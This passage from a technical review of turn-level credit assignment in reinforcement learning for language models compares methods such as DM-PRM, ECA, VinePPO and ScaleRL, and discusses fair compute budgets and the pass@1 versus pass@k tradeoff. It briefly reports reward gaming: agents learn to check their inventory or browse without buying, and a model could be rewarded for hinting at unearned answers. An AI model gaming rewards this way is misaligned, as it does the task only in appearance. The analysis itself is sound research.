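The gains over GRPO are 23.7, 29.2 and 13.1 points, by far the largest of the three methods. The gains over methods that already give turn-level credit are only 2 to 7 points, so much of the gain over GRPO comes from having some useful turn-level signal, and less from this particular source of it. Scoring costs under $20 per training run.

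Not every turn-level signal is useful. As a control, Fan and colleagues gave credit for any valid step that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 rounds of training, it completed 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% under plain GRPO and 72% with DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run.

On WebShop, DM-PRM's formula led the agent to browse without buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the formula gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. They acknowledge that the credit is not potential-based and can change what the agent finally learns.

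These results are weak evidence about pure reasoning. It is fairly easy to judge whether opening a fridge helps an agent find a potato, and the question for ALFWorld also includes a description of which kinds of move count as progress. Steps in exploratory mathematics are much harder to judge, as DeepSeek found.

### ECA: crediting the evidence

Wang and colleagues avoid judging the agent's words at all. Their method, Evidence-based Credit Assignment (ECA), gives a frozen copy of the model only the question and the documents found so far, and measures the log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over its tokens. Call this $\Phi(D)$ for a set of documents $D$. In the better of two versions, the raw credit for search $k$ is

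$$\frac{\Phi(D_{\text{end}})-\Phi(D_{k-1})}{6},$$

the gain from just before that search to the end of the last one. A search can therefore get credit for leading to a better one. ECA compares the result with other attempts at the question and withholds positive credit from searches that find nothing new. It then adds at most 0.2, in either direction, to the advantage of the query and of the reasoning just before it.

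The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on seven sets of questions. RLOO, another trajectory-level method, compares each attempt with the mean of the others.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| RLOO | 35.4 | 40.6 |
| GiGPO | 37.0 | 41.1 |
| ECA | 38.2 | 42.6 |

ECA beat GRPO by 1.0 point on the small model and by 4.8 on the larger one. On the larger model, however, RLOO also beat GRPO by nearly 3 points, so ECA's gain over the better trajectory-level method was 2.1. On the small model, GRPO beat RLOO by about 2 points. Since GRPO and RLOO assign credit in almost the same way, differences of this size may be due as much to normalisation or chance as to credit assignment.

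ECA produced a signal in 98% of the groups where every attempt failed. A signal alone was not enough, because a variant that credited only the words of the query, and not the reasoning before it, produced one just as often but scored 35.3% on the small model, below GRPO. With the full method, the small model repeated a query in 25% of its attempts, compared with 42% under GRPO.

This approach does not carry over to pure reasoning, because it relies on evidence the model did not write. The agent can raise $\Phi$ only by finding better documents. In a chain of reasoning, all the evidence is the model's own text, so a similar measure, such as the one in GRPO-VPS, can also reward the model for hinting at an answer it has not worked out.

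## How much accuracy does finer credit add in a fair comparison?

Most methods with finer credit have scored a few points higher than GRPO, but often something else differed too. In one experiment, FIPO used 32 sampled answers per problem and DAPO used 16. DeepSeek's early comparison of step scores with outcome rewards used learned reward models for both. In a fair comparison, both methods have the same starting model, problems, optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes) and amount of sampled text. They also need the same tuning effort, because a method whose developers tried ten settings will tend to beat one that was run with a single setting.

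### Eight extra endings per step

The amount of sampled text is the hardest of these to keep equal. Suppose an answer has 10 steps of 100 tokens each, and a method like VinePPO samples eight new endings from the start of every step. An ending from the first step is 1,000 tokens long, one from the second is 900, and so on down to 100 for the last. One ending from each step adds up to 5,500 tokens, so eight from each add up to 44,000. With the original answer, the total is 45,000 tokens, as much as 45 GRPO answers of the same length.

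Suppose both methods train on the same number of answers per step, and precise credit makes each step far more effective. After 100 steps, the method with extra endings has risen from 20% accuracy to 40%. The table uses invented learning curves to compare it with GRPO on three budgets.

| What is equal | GRPO training steps | GRPO | Eight endings per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100 | 28% | 40% |
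| Time, if the endings make each training step 5 times slower | 500 | 42% | 40% |
| Sampled tokens | 4,500 | 57% | 40% |

Finer credit wins by 12 points, roughly ties, or loses by 17, depending on which budget is held equal for the same two methods. Time is often the most relevant budget for a developer, and resampling can compare much better on time than on token count, as it did for VinePPO. But time depends on the hardware and its existing load, so a paper should report both time and token count.

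GRPO could also use its extra tokens for larger batches. At a point where the model succeeds half the time, a filler token should get zero credit, but GRPO's advantage for it is typically off by 0.5. Comparing eight endings sampled before the filler with eight sampled after it reduces the typical error to 0.25, which cuts the variance to a quarter of its original value. Averaging over 45 ordinary answers cuts it to 1/45, so the endings are a poor use of tokens here. They are a better use where the outcome is already settled, because all eight endings then have the same result.

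Zhang describes the choice between many attempts with crude credit and fewer with precise credit as an open question that no paper has answered systematically. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as trajectories get longer. This is doubtful for methods that resample at every step, because the compute they need relative to GRPO also grows. With 100 steps instead of 10, each answer in the example would take as much compute as 405 GRPO answers. The conjecture is more plausible for methods such as ProVer, which tests one segment per comparison, or methods that derive credit from the model's own probabilities.

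### What 42 papers report

Zhang also went through the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment to check how researchers make these comparisons. Fifteen of the papers are about reasoning and 27 are about agents or groups of agents.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison with a trajectory-level method | 40 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 in full, 21 in part |
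| A test that isolates the credit method from other changes | 39 |
| The extra cost of the credit method | 21 as a figure, 2 as an indirect figure, 12 in words only |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |

Nearly all the papers have a baseline, but fewer than half fully match it on model, data and budget. Half give no measure of uncertainty. Another seven repeat only the evaluation, which shows how much one trained model's score varies between tests but not how much the score would change if the model were trained again. Only one of the 15 reasoning papers repeats the training.

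These counts don't measure how much finer credit helps. A paper that doesn't report the resources it used may still describe a good method, and partial matching could favour either side. The reported gains can't be meaningfully averaged because the papers use different models, tests and budgets; Zhang removed an earlier table of gains for this reason. The 42 papers are not a random sample of the 56 core methods in the survey, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

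Relative gains can be mistaken for percentage points. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced ProVer, reports in its abstract relative gains over GRPO of 9.91% and 7.12%, which are 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points. ProVer is still one of the better-controlled cases because it also beat GRPO when GRPO was given the same number of extra attempts, though only on short agent tasks and without repeated training runs.

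For reasoning in a single text, the fairest comparisons involve methods that need little extra sampling, because the same number of training steps then takes about the same compute. GRPO-VPS beat GRPO by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and SHAPE beat GRPO by about 3. These results come from single short runs, so it is hard to tell whether gains of this size would recur in a second run or persist in a much longer one.

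### Faster learning or a higher ceiling?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied much longer runs, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total. They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. To each run they fitted the curve

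$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the accuracy after an amount of computation $C$, $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. How quickly the model improves depends on $C_{\text{mid}}$, the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$, which sets how steeply the curve rises.

The invented curves for GRPO and the eight endings follow this formula, with training steps in place of computation. Both start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, and $B$ is 1. GRPO takes 400 steps to reach half its gain, and the other method takes 100. The 12-point lead at 100 steps comes entirely from this difference in speed, and it would vanish if both runs continued long enough.

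A short comparison can pick the wrong method because training curves can cross. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches did better early in training but worse later, and that a limit of 14,000 tokens per answer did better at first than a limit of 32,000 but had a lower ceiling.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested each design choice twice. The first round changed one choice at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO, with runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. The second round combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, with runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

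| Choice | Effect in the baseline | Effect of reversing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's clipped loss | much higher ceiling | similar ceiling, slower learning |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | little difference |
| Averaging the loss over all answers to a problem together | highest ceiling of three options | similar ceiling |
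| How to scale the advantages | similar results | similar ceiling |

In their abstract, Khatri and colleagues list loss averaging among the details that mainly affect efficiency, which matches the second round better than the first. A choice that fixes a weakness in a poor recipe can make little difference in a good one that has already fixed it another way. For example, the more precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch between the inference and training engines, and they report that losses like those of GRPO and DAPO gain most from it. It helped again when they applied ScaleRL to a larger mixture-of-experts model.

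CISPO gives every token its own importance ratio but sets only an upper limit on it, so unlike DAPO, it never drops a token's update. In the first round, CISPO and GSPO, which uses a single ratio per answer, both had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. CISPO was marginally better than GSPO late in training, so the improvement did not require correcting at trajectory level. In the second round, the steepness $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If both runs reached half their gain after the same amount of computation, DAPO's loss would need about 16% more than CISPO to reach nine tenths of it.

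Tuning accounts for part of such differences. Khatri and colleagues say that a carefully tuned version of DAPO's loss can reach a ceiling similar to CISPO's, but that CISPO is much less sensitive to its clipping limit. A researcher who tries only one setting would see a larger gap between the two than one who tries several.

Three identical ScaleRL runs gave accuracy ceilings that varied by about 2 percentage points either way on a test with 1,000 problems. Chance affects scores more on the AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the gains of 1 to 3 points that many papers on credit methods report need repeated runs to be convincing.

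Every run in these experiments gave all the tokens in an answer the same advantage, so none of them tested finer credit. Khatri and colleagues leave denser rewards to future work. There is some reason to expect finer credit to affect the speed of learning more than the ceiling. Unbiased estimates like VinePPO's have the same average gradient as the simplest form of uniform credit and differ from it only in noise. Less noise should help a model learn faster but leave the long-run result much the same, unless the noise would have made training collapse. Consistent with this, the Qwen team's stable runs ended at similar accuracy despite their different recipes. Scores from a learned judge and bonuses for entropy change the average gradient, so they can raise or lower the ceiling.

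### Two meanings of better

Accuracy in all these comparisons usually means the chance that a single answer is right, which papers call pass@1. A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes pass@1 as reliability and pass@k as coverage. It recommends estimating both from the same samples. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the estimate is

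$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no right one. For a problem with 2 right answers out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%.

Training can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts. Suppose a model solves three problems with probabilities of 70%, 70% and 30%, and always gives the same wrong answer when it fails. If training makes it favour its most common answer more strongly, these probabilities might become 90%, 90% and 10%. Average accuracy then rises from 57% to 63% because the model is more consistent, even though it has learned no new mathematics. On the third problem, the chance of at least one right answer in eight falls from 94% to 57%.

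*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) measures this by dividing the errors in single answers into four groups. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its likeliest tokens more often, removes the first group. A majority vote over many answers removes the second. In the third, the model sometimes finds the right answer but gives another answer more often. In the fourth, it never finds the right answer. The table shows invented figures for 100 single answers, one to each of 100 problems, that follow the pattern Fan found for GRPO.

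| Kind of error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature removes it | 10 | 3 |
| Majority vote removes it | 12 | 5 |
| Right answer appears but is not the most common | 13 | 16 |
| Right answer never appears | 25 | 25 |
| All errors | 60 | 49 |

Accuracy rises by 11 points here, but the model doesn't find the right answer to any additional problem, and the number of problems a majority vote gets right falls from 62 to 59. In Fan's measurements, almost all of the errors GRPO removed were in the first two groups. The third group grew and the fourth stayed the same.

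Fan traces this to the objective. Let $q(a)$ be the share of the model's answers that equal $a$, and let $a^*$ be the right answer. Then

$$q(a^*)=\tfrac12\Big(2q(a^*)-\sum_a q(a)^2\Big)+\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

The part in brackets is a form of the Brier score, which is highest on average when the shares match how likely each answer is to be right. The last sum grows whenever the model concentrates on fewer answers, right or wrong. The identity is exact, but it does not by itself explain why a wrong answer would become more likely, because the exact gradient of accuracy on a single problem always makes the right answer more likely. A more probable cause is that the model uses the same parameters for different problems. A general tendency to commit to the likeliest answer raises average accuracy when that answer is usually right, and the tendency carries over to problems where that answer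 is wrong.

Other studies partly agree. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that training on checked answers raises accuracy on easier questions but lowers it on the hardest. But *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a 3.3-point rise in single-answer accuracy on arithmetic with no loss of coverage.

Reinforcement learning can also expand the set of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports training a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. The starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts, because the gap between the two models was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. Whether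 a right answer appears depends on how many answers the researchers sample. If its probability is 0.1% per attempt, it has a 6% chance of appearing within 64 attempts and a 63% chance within 1,000.

### Has finer credit helped models solve new problems?

A large gain in accuracy doesn't reliably bring a large gain in coverage, even when training gives every token its own signal. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) trained a student model to match the token probabilities of expert models. On competition problems, the student beat GRPO by 9.8 points on single answers, but by only 1.4 points on coverage, where one right answer in 32 was enough. The signal came from other models rather than the outcome, so this didn't test credit assignment, but finer credit could produce the same pattern.

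*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model already knows the reasoning paths it needs, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches it to choose the right branch at a few points. The paper reproduces the improvement from reinforcement learning without using it. If this argument is right, finer credit would help the model find those points sooner, making it more reliable without extending what it can solve.

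There is little direct evidence. GTPO solved more AIME problems at least once than GRPO-S did, and FIPO solved only one more than DAPO on each test. Fan's measurements are for GRPO, and no comparable breakdown seems to exist for VinePPO, SPO or the other methods that assign credit below the trajectory.

Finer credit might reduce Fan's third group of errors, in which right answers are rare. When only one attempt in 50 succeeds, GRPO has few successes to average over, and knowing which step made the difference would let the model learn more from each one. But developers can also encourage rare successes while still giving every token in an answer the same advantage. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains for pass@k instead of pass@1 and shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, this amounts to scaling the reward differently for each problem. If a model solves a problem with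 probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. With $k=8$, this factor is 3.8 at a success rate of 10% and almost zero at 90%, so training concentrates on hard problems.

For the fourth group, credit based only on outcomes provides almost no signal, because resampled endings nearly always fail too. Progressive point matching gets a signal from such problems, and its success on problems that a model of the same size had failed 16 times comes closest to testing finer credit on new problems. But the method also learned from reference solutions.
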